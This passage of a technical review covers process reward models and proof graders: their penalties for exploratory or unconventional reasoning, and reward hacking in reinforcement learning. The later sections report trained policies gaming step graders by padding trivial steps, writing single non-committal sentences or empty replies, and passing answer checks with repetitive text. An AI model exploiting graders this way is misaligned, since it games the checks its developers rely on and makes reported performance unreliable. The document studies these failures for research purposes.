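| PRM | Accepted, no errors | Accepted, error later corrected |
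|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork's 7B PRM | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd | 79% | 27% |

The drop is severe for Math-Shepherd but much smaller for Qwen's PRM, the one that failed to help the reasoning models. It may do better partly because it is lenient. In a separate test by Yang and colleagues, 37% of the steps it accepted were wrong. Genuine corrections may also be less common than the style suggests, since *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most reflections in long traces leave the candidate answer unchanged.

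A low score for a withdrawn formula isn't a mistake, because the formula is still false. The damage comes from aggregation. If the minimum step score decides the trace's score, one false start ruins a solution that ends with a sound argument. (Graders of proofs face a similar choice about abandoned attempts.)

### Longer traces and other subjects

Long traces also give a PRM more opportunities to make mistakes, even if it isn't biased toward any style. If it wrongly faults 2% of valid steps, independently of each other, a sound trace of 10 steps passes every step 82% of the time, but one of 100 steps does so only 13% of the time. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. Under certain assumptions about step errors, a PRM's expected squared error on a logarithmic scale grows at least linearly with the number of steps.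 The corresponding bound for a grader that scores the whole solution at once doesn't depend on length.

One study compared four kinds of grader, first in mathematics and then across 14 subjects, including law. Two were process reward models (PRMs), which grade each step, and two were whole-solution graders, trained only on whether the final answer was right. In each pair, one grader output a score directly and the other wrote a critique first. In mathematics, the two graders that wrote critiques did best, and the score-only PRM did better than the score-only whole-solution grader. Across the 14 subjects, the whole-solution grader that wrote critiques did best, the PRM that wrote critiques did worst, and the two score-only graders performed about equally.

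Length may explain part of this reversal. The critique-writing PRM's advantage over choosing the most common answer tended to be smaller in subjects with longer traces (correlation −0.61). For the PRM that only output scores, as Qwen's does, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). This is much weaker support for the theory than its proof might suggest. The traces also came mainly from ordinary models and were often short, so the experiment is better evidence about length and subject than about exploratory writing.

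The labels for the 14 subjects came from a language model, and Lee and colleagues suspect that errors in these labels also hurt the PRMs. When they flipped labels in PRM800K, the score-only PRM got much worse, while the critique-writing one held up well. However, the critique-writing PRM's training data included only critiques whose verdicts matched the labels on every step up to the first error. If each verdict matches 95% of the time, 60% of 10-step traces pass this filter but only 21% of 30-step traces do, so the PRM trains mostly on short ones. This PRM helped least in the subjects where the filter distorted trace lengths most. But better labels and a looser filter, which let more traces through, neither brought the lengths much closer to those in the test nor improved performance, so the cause remains uncertain.

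Lee and colleagues also report that PRMs do badly on solutions with an incorrect step but a correct answer, which make up 15.3% of their ProcessBench cases. They describe these solutions as recoveries from earlier mistakes. Some probably are, but others may have reached the right answer by luck, and a PRM should reject those. Counting every correct answer as a success favors graders trained on final answers.

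### PRMs trained on long traces

Training a PRM on longer text changes what it selects. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* compared two PRMs from RLHFlow, one of which had trained on longer solutions and steps. Searches guided by that PRM produced nearly twice as many tokens as searches guided by the other. Training on exploratory traces might therefore make a PRM more likely to accept them, whether or not it makes the PRM more accurate.

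Yang and colleagues trained a PRM on 1.7 million samples from such traces. A judge model labelled the data, with instructions to mark a step wrong if it built on an earlier error, but right if it corrected the error or began a sound new approach. When choosing among 64 solutions by a model that writes long traces, their PRM got 81.6% of MATH500 problems right, compared with 77.6% for Qwen's. In step-by-step search the difference was smaller, 75.0% against 73.8%. On 30 harder competition problems, the new PRM chose correctly on eight and Qwen's on five, but Math-Shepherd also chose correctly on eight.

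The new labelling rule may explain little of the gains. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained one PRM on labels that continued past the first error and another on labels that stopped there, adding extra solutions so that both had the same number of labels. Each PRM picked a correct solution from 64 candidates on 79.2% of MATH500 problems. On the 30 harder problems, the PRM trained with the new rule picked correctly on two more. The rule's main benefit seems to be that it produces more labels per solution.

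Zou and colleagues found that existing PRMs judged exploratory traces poorly. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen's PRM gave overlapping scores to traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model, but separated the two models' polished final responses more clearly. This is consistent with the PRM having trouble with the traces' style, although the traces may also differ less in quality than the responses do. Zou and colleagues also used PRMs to choose 1,000 traces for training another model, which they tested on MATH500.

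| How the 1,000 traces were chosen | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 68.4% |
| Math-Shepherd | 67.8% |
| Qwen's 72B PRM, from the traces | 77.0% |
| Qwen's 72B PRM, from the final responses | 77.8% |
| People | 78.8% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 84.8% |

Zou and colleagues emphasize that existing PRMs did worse than people, but Qwen's did much better than random selection even when scoring exploratory traces. In reinforcement learning, adding the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM to a reward for correct answers raised a reasoning model's MATH500 accuracy from 89.6% to 92.8%, and using ReasonFlux-PRM instead raised it to 94.8%. A PRM can therefore be useful for scoring exploratory traces in training even if it is a poor guide to the next step.

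These specialized PRMs narrow the gap, but neither team tested its PRM on the models that got worse in the experiment by Dontsov and colleagues. Qwen's PRM was still the strongest overall on ProcessBench in a comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), but a high score there evidently doesn't guarantee that a PRM will guide a reasoning model well. Feng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, when prompted to grade steps, scored about 84 on ProcessBench, while Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78. But when models graded their own answers to difficult problems, fewer than 10% of the solutions they accepted were correct.

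ReasonFlux-PRM also introduces a format criterion. Its training scores combine a judge's assessment of each step with the step's similarity in meaning to the final response and to the previous step. The judge's assessment is included partly to keep useful steps from scoring low when they don't resemble the response. Even so, the comparison with the response would lower the score of a valid approach that the model explored but left out of its answer, and raise the score of a mistake that also appears in the response.

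## Grading proofs that depart from the reference solution

Graders of competition proofs often receive a reference solution, usually the official one, and a marking scheme that lists checkpoints and deductions. Both can help a grader tell real progress from confident writing. But they describe only one or a few approaches, and a valid proof can use another. Proof grading is therefore the most direct test of whether graders penalize sound but unconventional work.

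### Derivation B under a marking scheme

Many olympiads score each proof from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme that divides the points among the main steps. Suppose the scheme for the sum 1 + 3 + … + 99 is based on the textbook formula. A literal grader gives points only for the listed steps, while a flexible one also accepts a different step that serves the same purpose.

| Checkpoint | A, literal | B, literal | B, flexible | C, literal |
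|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows that there are 50 terms (2 points) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Shows that the terms average 50 (3 points) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Obtains 2500 (2 points) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 2 | 7 | 3 |

Derivation B proves the result completely by cancelling squares. But it never gives the number of terms or their average, so a literal grader gives it 2 points, fewer than derivation C gets with a wrong answer. The flexible grader gives B all 7 because B's last bracket, 50² − 49², establishes the number of terms, and the cancelling makes the average unnecessary.

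A rule that every complete proof earns 7 points would also fix B's score, but it wouldn't help an unfinished attempt. If a solver writes each odd number as a difference of squares and then cancels incorrectly, the idea deserves some credit, but no checkpoint corresponds to it.

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write grading schemes from reference solutions. The prompt asked for a separate list of checkpoints for each valid approach, but the model mostly had only the approaches in the reference to work from. One scheme gives its last two points for proving a lemma about polynomials. It lists only the two proofs in the reference, one using Rolle's theorem and the other using Descartes' rule of signs.

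The experts who reviewed the schemes noticed the same limitation. For one olympiad problem, the official scheme gave partial credit based on the strength of the bound proved, by any method, while the generated scheme gave it for completing steps of the official solution. The experts still considered about 85% of the final schemes reasonable and high-quality.

### What the reference and scheme add

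Ma and colleagues used these schemes to build ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs that three language models wrote for 145 competition problems. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 7, with instructions to treat the scheme as a guide to the expected route and to credit valid alternatives. Two experts independently scored 41% of the proofs, and their scores differed by at most one point on 87.5% of those.

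The researchers then had several models grade the proofs using different documents. The table shows the results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model and the best grader they tested. Bias is the model's average score minus the experts'.

| What o3 received | Average error | Bias | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and scheme | 0.96 | −0.01 | 76.5% |
| Scheme only | 1.07 | −0.38 | 72.8% |
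| Reference only | 1.33 | +0.48 | 65.3% |
| Neither | 1.68 | +0.92 | 49.5% |

Without either document, o3 scored weak proofs (worth 0 to 2 points) an average of 1.7 points too high. Ma and colleagues also read the 20 proofs for which o3's scores with and without the documents differed most, all by at least 4 points. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation concealed a fundamental error. For one problem from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, o3 gave a proof 7 points without the documents. With them, it detected that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point.

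The researchers chose these 20 cases because they were extreme, and the cases compare two versions of the grader with each other, not with the experts. But together with the bias figures, they are good evidence that reference material reduces false credit, at least for a strong model.

The documents also seem to reduce false penalties on average. For strong proofs, worth 5 to 7 points, o3 gave an average of 0.8 points more with the documents than without them. A grader that can't solve a problem can easily overestimate or underestimate how far a proof has got. But this average covers all strong proofs, so if most of them resembled the reference, the gain could come entirely from those, and o3 could still have scored the others lower with the documents than without them.

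Comparing the model's scores with the experts' may also fail to reveal when a scheme undervalues an unusual method, because the experts and the model used the same schemes. Both could undervalue the method, and the measured error would stay low. Some of their agreement does depend on dividing the points in the same way. When the researchers gave o3 a new scheme that Gemini had written from the same reference with the same prompt, o3's average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16.

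### Correct proofs with low scores

The researchers' final grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both documents and takes the median score. It gave 10.8% of the proofs at least two points too many and 12.2% at least two points too few. Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions on which several runs differed from the experts by at least two points.

Some correct proofs scored close to zero because they came after an abandoned attempt. In one, DeepSeek-R1 wrote wrong equations for the divisors of a number, drew a false conclusion, then started again and solved the problem correctly. The experts graded the final argument, but ProofGrader also counted the errors in the first attempt. Deleting that attempt would leave the proof's substance unchanged, so this is a false penalty for format. A judge might reasonably deduct something if the solver never withdrew the false conclusion, but the prompt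 for writing schemes suggests capping the score at 5 for contradictory claims, still far above zero.

ProofGrader also took points off twice for the same mistake and required justification for trivial steps. In o3's coordinate proof for a geometry problem, it treated all the later relations between angles and lines as unproved because of a single mislabeled point.

ProofGrader sometimes gave high scores to proofs whose sections and lemmas matched the grading scheme even though the central claim was false. A scheme can therefore introduce its own format cue, because a proof can look right by resembling the expected answer as well as by resembling mathematics in general.

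### Choosing from several reference solutions

A grader can avoid depending on a single reference solution by collecting several. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) uses solutions from a forum for discussing competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorts these into groups of similar solutions, finds the group closest to the proof being graded, and writes a grading scheme from that group. In one version, a proof reaches a milestone if it proves the same intermediate statement as the reference or an equivalent one.

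This would help derivation B if someone on the forum had cancelled squares, since B would then get a scheme of its own. If nobody had, the system would fall back on the nearest group, perhaps the textbook formula, and B would be no better off. So the method can handle routes that are unusual but known, but it helps much less with new ones. Another version of the system gives more points for ideas that are hard to think of. That could make things worse for a new proof, which may avoid the hardest idea in the reference.

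RefGrader also treats any contradiction between the proof and the reference as an error in the proof. The rule is sound in principle, because true statements about the same problem can't contradict each other. But the two solutions may use the same letter for different quantities, and a careless grader could mistake this for a contradiction.

Mahdavi and colleagues report that their system agreed with human graders more closely than a single request without references did, which tended to over-score weak and partly correct solutions. They also explain that partial credit is difficult to assign when solutions use different methods, because a grader may be able to solve the problem by one method and still not know how close an attempt by another came.

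### Strict and flexible instructions

The instructions given to a grader can matter as much as the documents. In ProofGrader's prompt, the grading scheme is advisory. If a proof uses a different but valid method, the model should match its steps to checkpoints with the same logical role, and it should not deduct points for a listed step that the method makes unnecessary. This is the flexible treatment of derivation B. Ma and colleagues compared this prompt with a strict one to award points according to the scheme. Rank agreement in the table runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well a model ordered the proofs of the same problem.

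| Grader | Prompt | Average error | Bias | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | flexible | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| o3 | strict | 1.10 | −0.30 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | flexible | 1.34 | +0.63 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | strict | 1.23 | +0.32 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | flexible | 1.37 | +0.76 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | strict | 1.27 | +0.40 | 0.44 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that strong models can apply a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer guidance. The figures could also have a simpler explanation. The strict prompt lowered all three models' scores by about a third of a point, which made scores more accurate for the two models that had been too generous and less accurate for the one that hadn't. Agreement with the correct ranking of the proofs fell slightly for all three. This measure is coarse with only three proofs per problem, but the drop would be expected if strict grading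 sometimes ranked a valid alternative below a weaker conventional proof. General harshness towards good proofs could also cause it.

The strict prompt may also explain why, in the earlier table, o3 scored proofs 0.38 points too low when it had only the scheme. Its prompt there told it to follow the scheme exactly. When it had both the scheme and the reference solution, with strict instructions, it still scored proofs 0.30 points too low. Most of the under-scoring therefore probably came from the instructions rather than the missing reference.

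In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a strict prompt worked best with a small grader. They needed a cheap grader for training a small model to write proofs with reinforcement learning, so they tested five prompts with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 438 human-scored solutions to 22 problems. For each solution, they calculated how far the grader's score was above or below its average for that problem, and compared this with the same figure for the human scores. The strict prompt had the lowest error, 1.21 points, compared with 1.43 for the flexible one and up to 1.57 for the others.

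Qu and colleagues describe the strict prompt as one that rejects solutions that deviate from the scheme, but its text is less consistent. It keeps the instruction to map a different method to equivalent checkpoints, but replaces the flexible prompt's instruction not to automatically penalize a proof for omitting an unnecessary step with an instruction to "auto-penalize" omissions. A grader could give derivation B 7 points by mapping its method to equivalent checkpoints, or 2 by penalizing its omissions.

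The test set may have favored strict graders. It came from MathArena, a platform that evaluates language models on mathematics, where many solutions score zero. When Mahdavi and colleagues used MathArena solutions to two of the same kinds of competition, they kept only about 14% of those that scored zero, to get a more balanced set. A grader that readily withholds credit will do well on data with many bad proofs, because it has few good ones to wrongly reject.

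Adding a reference solution to the scheme raised the QED-Nano grader's error from 1.19 to 1.26 on a second test set. The difference is small, and the set's correct scores came from another model, Gemini 3 Pro, but the result suggests that not every grader benefits from having both documents, as o3 did.

How a grader scores proofs that depart from the reference solution matters more in training than in evaluation, because training makes a valid approach rarer if it scores lower than the others. Qu and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each problem and rewarded each attempt relative to the rest, with no KL penalty and only a very small bonus for varied output. They also removed problems on which the grader judged every attempt unsuccessful. This saves computation on problems that are too hard, but it would also remove a problem if the grader didn't recognize the only valid solutions the model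 could produce.

### What people accept as a proof

Human judges don't necessarily need a marking scheme. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 judges label 5,062 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. The judges all had experience of the International Mathematical Olympiad or its national selection rounds, and they saw an official solution when one was available. They had no checkpoints, so they could mark a complete proof by an unexpected method correct without matching it to a list of expected steps.

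They did need rules about gaps, so the instructions set out how many omissions and mistakes a correct proof could contain, to keep the judges from being too strict. ProofGrader's prompt instead allows partial credit for gaps. A claim earns points only if the proof justifies it adequately, and a plausible claim with too little justification earns a conservative share. Derivation D would therefore lose points for the unexplained 25, even though the sum is right. A judge who can only answer "correct" or "incorrect" has to decide whether the omission is serious enough to make the whole solution incorrect.

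Rules about which results a proof may cite affect unusual proofs more. A solver can cite a standard theorem by name but has to prove an unfamiliar lemma, so two equally brief proofs may not be equally well justified. In the ProofBench study, the instructions to the models that wrote the proofs allowed well-known results, roughly those famous enough to have a Wikipedia page, but warned that using any result from beyond school or early university mathematics would earn zero. A valid proof that used a specialized theorem would break this rule, so a low score would reflect the competition's rules rather than a grading error. The warning also discourages models from attempting such proofs, which leaves fewer of them in the data.

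About 10% of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus went to two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Dekoninck and colleagues calculate from this that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, since two independent judges with that error rate would disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of the proofs. The calculation assumes that the judges' mistakes are unrelated. If both judges wrongly reject a proof because its method is unfamiliar, their agreement makes the estimated error rate too low.

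Judges could also abstain when a proof was too complex or convoluted, which is sensible because a guess would be worse than no label. But an original argument is more likely to look convoluted than a familiar one, so the corpus may contain fewer unconventional proofs than the models wrote.

MathArena still relies on people for its final scores. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the platform, graders wrote their own grading schemes for one undergraduate competition. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a jury of language models first graded the solutions, and people then reviewed them all because model judges have known biases. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, scored 98%. At that level, the main concern is that graders will penalize valid proofs. A grader that rejects a tenth of valid proofs will wrongly reject two out of 100 proofs if 20 are valid, and nine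 if 90 are.

### Graders in late 2026

In the most recent large comparison, model graders were still less consistent than experts. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues built 48 test proofs by planting errors in reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that gives larger differences more weight. Two experts had a kappa of 0.76. With a reference solution and grading scheme, every model stayed below 0.70, whether it graded once or voted over 16 attempts. Without either, the best model reached 0.53.

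Some smaller models did better without the documents. Experts had scored one proof 2, and Kimi K2.5, an open model, gave it an average of 1.94 over 16 attempts with only the problem and the proof. With the grading scheme, Kimi gave it 7 every time. The scheme offered points for proving that M is the center of a certain circle. Kimi accepted the proof's claim to have done this, although without the scheme it had marked the supporting steps as unclear or false. Ospanov and colleagues conclude that small graders match the wording of each checkpoint and overlook how an early error affects later steps.

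So reference material doesn't always reduce false credit. These test proofs are especially hard to grade because they are damaged copies of the reference and therefore contain the language of the grading scheme. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had a kappa of 0.02 on these proofs and 0.70 on ProofBench, with a reference and scheme in both cases. Part of the gap may come from a different mix of scores, but a flawed proof that closely follows the expected route is evidently harder to catch than most flawed proofs that models write unprompted.

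The prompts reproduced in the paper differ in how they handle proofs that take another route. MathArena's prompt requires the model to adhere to the scheme and doesn't mention other methods. The prompt for a system called ProofAutoGrader includes a note that the reference shows just one valid approach and that discarded attempts should not lower the score of a complete proof. The rule on discarded attempts would prevent the near-zero scores that ProofGrader gave for them. But the same prompt generally allows no credit for partial results that the guidelines don't list, so an unfinished proof by another route would probably still get nothing.

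Ospanov and colleagues used a method called MABGrader to improve agreement. A model writes a defense of each possible score from 0 to 7, then judges how well the defenses hold up, devoting more of its attempts to the promising ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and the average over-scoring fell from 1.4 points to 0.3. When two scores are equally well defended, the method chooses the lower. In one example this correctly turned a 7 into a 5, because the model could present an algebra error either as a typing slip or as a real gap. The same rule could hurt an unfamiliar proof, because a model that can't tell whether an unusual argument works may find a low score and a high one equally plausible, and the method would then choose the low one.

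The researchers also trained graders on artificial proofs with planted errors. In these proofs, the parts that earn full marks may closely paraphrase the reference, while the faulty parts depart from it. A model could therefore fit many of the scores by treating any departure from the reference as a mistake. Training still improved grading on ProofBench, where models had written the proofs themselves. The 9-billion-parameter model's kappa rose from 0.70 to 0.79 and its average over-scoring fell from 1.1 points to 0.15, so it must have learned something that transfers. These gains don't show whether it also became harsher towards valid alternatives, and researchers can't measure that with a test set made from damaged reference solutions.

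### The missing measurement

None of these studies reports grading errors separately for proofs that follow a reference solution and proofs that don't, so none measures how often graders wrongly penalize valid proofs that use novel methods. ProofGrader's 12.2% covers all proofs, most of them flawed, and all reasons for scoring too low, so it can't be used as an estimate of that rate.

Average error is a poor measure of how well a grader handles valid proofs that differ from the reference solution. If 5% of the proofs in a test set are of this kind and a grader wrongly deducts 3 points from each, the average error rises by only 0.15 points. This is less than the change Ma and colleagues saw when they replaced one grading scheme with another based on the same reference.

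Ma and colleagues had ProofGrader choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for a perfect selector. Even a grader that rejected every unusual proof could do this well, as long as each batch contained an equally good conventional one.

The forum solutions behind RefGrader would allow a better test. Researchers could grade a correct solution twice, once with a scheme written from its own group of solutions and once with a scheme written from another group. Since the proof would be the same, a lower score under the second scheme would show how many points it lost for taking an unexpected route. Researchers would also have to grade flawed versions of the same solutions both ways, to rule out a grader that is merely lenient.

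## What models learn when trained to please a step grader

Most of the graders described so far scored reasoning that already existed. In reinforcement learning, the policy also changes in response to the scores, so a weakness in the grader that affects few ordinary traces can come to affect nearly all the traces the policy produces. Some policies trained on step scores have stopped solving problems altogether, while others have done better than policies trained only on final answers.

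### How step scores become rewards

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning model of that name, describes the method. The policy writes a group of solutions to the same problem (16 in DeepSeek's case), and training compares each solution's reward r with the others:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

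Solutions with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely.

Suppose a problem is so hard that all four solutions in a group are wrong. An outcome reward gives each of them zero, so the policy learns nothing. A PRM might score them 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30. The last one then has an advantage of 1.73, and training makes that wrong solution more likely. If it had scored only 0.12, its advantage would still be 1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. So if the scores differ only because the PRM favors one layout, a slight preference can affect training as strongly as a large one. The policy only has to write an overrated solution by chance for training to make similar ones more common.

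When each step has its own reward, training usually credits a step with that reward plus the rewards of all later steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm of the PRM's score as the reward. The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so extra steps can only lower the total. If the reward is the score itself, every added step raises the total, even a poor one.

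### Two PRMs as the only reward

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American math competition with 30 problems a year. The only reward was the PRM's score. One run used Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, and the other used Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM.

The policy trained with Skywork's PRM learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. Its average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while its accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. This PRM is supposed to estimate the chance of success, so a score of 0.8 should mean that about 80% of solutions are right.

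With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy now responded to every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The PRM arguably scored that sentence correctly, since it is meant to find wrong steps and the sentence contains no error. The problem was using the lowest step score as the whole reward, which let a trace score well by making no claims. Requiring an answer would have prevented this collapse, but it would not have helped with Skywork's PRM, where the policy did write solutions and the PRM overrated them.

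### The rewording test

To find out how much of the higher reward depended on style, Tiwari and colleagues had solutions reworded without changing their mathematical content. They used Skywork's PRM and problems from the 2025 AIME, which the policy had not trained on. Training raised the average score of the policy's solutions from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered their average to 0.472. The researchers attribute the lost 0.169, which is 43% of the gain, to style.

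They call the remaining 57% the content component, but it doesn't measure better reasoning. Rewording a solution doesn't change its false claims, its method or the order of its steps. If the PRM overrates solutions that introduce many variables or finish with a check, it will overrate the reworded versions too. The scores are also implausible as estimates of success. A score of 0.472 would mean that the policy solved nearly half of the new problems, when it had solved at most 4% of the ones it trained on.

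The 43% is also rough, because the calculation has no control. Rewording the untrained policy's solutions might have lowered their scores too. If it had lowered them by 0.02, which is the average drop for ordinary traces under Skywork's larger PRM, the share due to style would be 38%. The rewording could also have repaired or damaged some arguments.

The contrast between that drop of 0.02 and the 0.169 here is more informative than the percentage. The difference in size between the two PRMs may explain part of it, but training seems to have moved the policy towards solutions whose scores depend on their wording. A PRM's scores can therefore change little when researchers reword ordinary solutions, even though the PRM has biases that a policy will exploit.

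The experiment is better evidence of what can go wrong than of what usually does. The policy was small and the problems were far too hard for it, so nearly every group the PRM ranked must have contained only wrong solutions. On easier problems, a policy can also raise its score by solving more of them. No outcome reward corrected the PRM, the training set was tiny, and the paper describes only one run with each PRM.

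### Padding and empty answers

Policies have also exploited PRMs in larger experiments, even when correct answers earned a reward too. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added the PRM's scores for all the steps to a reward for the right answer. A correct answer earned 5 points and each step up to 1, so six routine steps scoring 0.9 each earned more than solving the problem.

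The policy learned to write many very short steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with headings such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98 and 0.96 but made no progress on the problem. Later steps were single words or emoji. The PRM gave these low scores, such as 0.13 for the word "nothing", but even a low score added to the total, which reached 146.42.

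The untrained model solved 24.9% of MATH, a set of competition problems. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%, but with the step scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after the first pass through the data.

Gao and colleagues stopped the padding with two changes to the rewards. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so a step can lose points but never gain them. The second gives each step its own score minus the next step's, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last gets nothing. Steps scoring 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 would then get 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0. The total always equals the first step's score, here 0.9, so adding steps doesn't raise it. With both changes, accuracy was 31.4%, less than a point above training on answers alone. Most of the benefit came from preventing harm, although the combination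 also helped five other models on nearly every measure.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) also blames adding up step scores. Its PRM can give negative scores, but a solution with three set-up steps that score 0.8 each and two faulty steps that score −0.4 and −0.3 would still total 1.7.

| Step | PRM score | Credit from adding later scores | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
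| Set-up 1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Set-up 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Set-up 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Faulty step 1 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Faulty step 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

When step scores are added together, training encourages the set-up and discourages the attempt to solve the problem, so the policy learns to discuss problems without solving them. The alternative is to use the minimum score, which gives every step up to the worst one the worst step's score and gives later steps nothing. In the experiments, training with added scores collapsed at training step 25, even when some problems also had a reward for correct answers. Training with the minimum remained stable for much longer.

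It did not fully solve the problem. When the PRM was the only reward, every run eventually produced irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or empty ones. In the one run for which Cheng and colleagues report the timing, this began at step 270. They attribute it to the PRM scoring each step without information about whether another follows, so it can't penalize a reply for stopping there. Something similar happened with Qwen's PRM in the AIME experiment, where the reward was also a minimum.

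Outcome rewards also miss some bad solutions. In one run that combined outcome and step rewards, with the step scores doubled, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still contained the right answer. The answer checker passed them, and training collapsed within five updates.

Similar patterns appear outside standard mathematical training. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) used a PRM to train models that write by gradually refining a whole text. The PRM's reward rose steadily, but performance on the tasks did not improve. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a judge rewarded video-editing agents for behavior such as inspecting the video and reflecting on results. The agents learned to do this so much that they often stopped before producing a final result. Phasing out the process reward early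 in training avoided the resulting decline in performance, but the average score on three types of task was then 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from outcome rewards alone.

### Why some developers avoided process rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for not using PRMs to train its reasoning model:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be unsatisfactory, and human labels don't scale.
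- A PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process.

The first two reasons match the problems with step boundaries and labels that other researchers have measured. The report gives no figures for its own attempts, so readers can't tell how large the losses were or which PRMs the developers tried. It says these failures don't mean the approach can't work, and that PRMs are good at ranking solutions and guiding searches. But it found their benefits in large-scale training small compared with the cost.

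For problems with checkable answers, DeepSeek used simple rules instead of a PRM, rewarding correct answers and a required layout. Training with these rules raised an early version of the model from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, which makes a PRM hard to justify for such problems. The result is less relevant to proofs, for which DeepSeek later trained DeepSeekMath-V2 on a model's grades.

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, report an even broader failure. Their tasks required models to follow a chain of equations or logical rules and to recognize when no conclusion followed. They split the reasoning into steps at sentence boundaries, new lines or explicit markers, and scored the steps with a judge model, rules that checked intermediate values, or measures of the policy's uncertainty. None of these process rewards helped any of the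 three small models, though the paper gives no numbers.

A preference for format can't fully explain this, because rules that check intermediate values are hard to satisfy with good style alone. The tasks may also have been too difficult for the models to learn from their own attempts. GRPO with outcome rewards failed on the equations too. All three models learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which was right for half of the questions. Adding one correct solution to each group raised accuracy from 50% to between 61% and 99%. The failure of process rewards is therefore weak evidence against PRMs in settings where a policy already succeeds some of the time.

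### Runs where step scores helped

Cheng and colleagues also provide some of the clearest evidence that step scores can help. They trained three models on about 8,000 competition problems, using rewards from their PRM, rewards for correct answers, or both. In the combined runs, only a tenth of the problems had a reward for the correct answer. The table shows average accuracy on five problem sets.

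| Model | Before training | Correct answers only | Step scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The PRM was about as good a reward as answer checking, even without any correct answers. The policy could solve many of these problems from the start, so it could raise its score by reasoning well, unlike the small model trained on AIME problems. But the figures come from the best saved version of each model. A developer training on step scores alone would still need some correct answers to know when to stop, because the PRM's reward keeps rising after the policy begins to exploit it.

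The largest gain in the last column is also less reliable than it looks. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combined reward's lead over step scores alone comes almost entirely from one small competition set, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. Without that set, the lead would shrink from 4.0 points to 0.6 for this model but would be about 2.5 points for each of the other two, so combining the rewards seems to have helped.

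A grader can also do better than answer checking without using any correct answers. In *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), a 14-billion-parameter PRM wrote an assessment of every step and then gave the whole solution a yes-or-no verdict, which was the only source of reward. The resulting 7-billion-parameter policy did better than one trained with answer checking on all six sets of problems, averaging 47.4% compared with 43.9%. With a PRM that gave step verdicts without explanations, the average was 44.1%, so most of the advantage appeared only when the PRM wrote out its checks.

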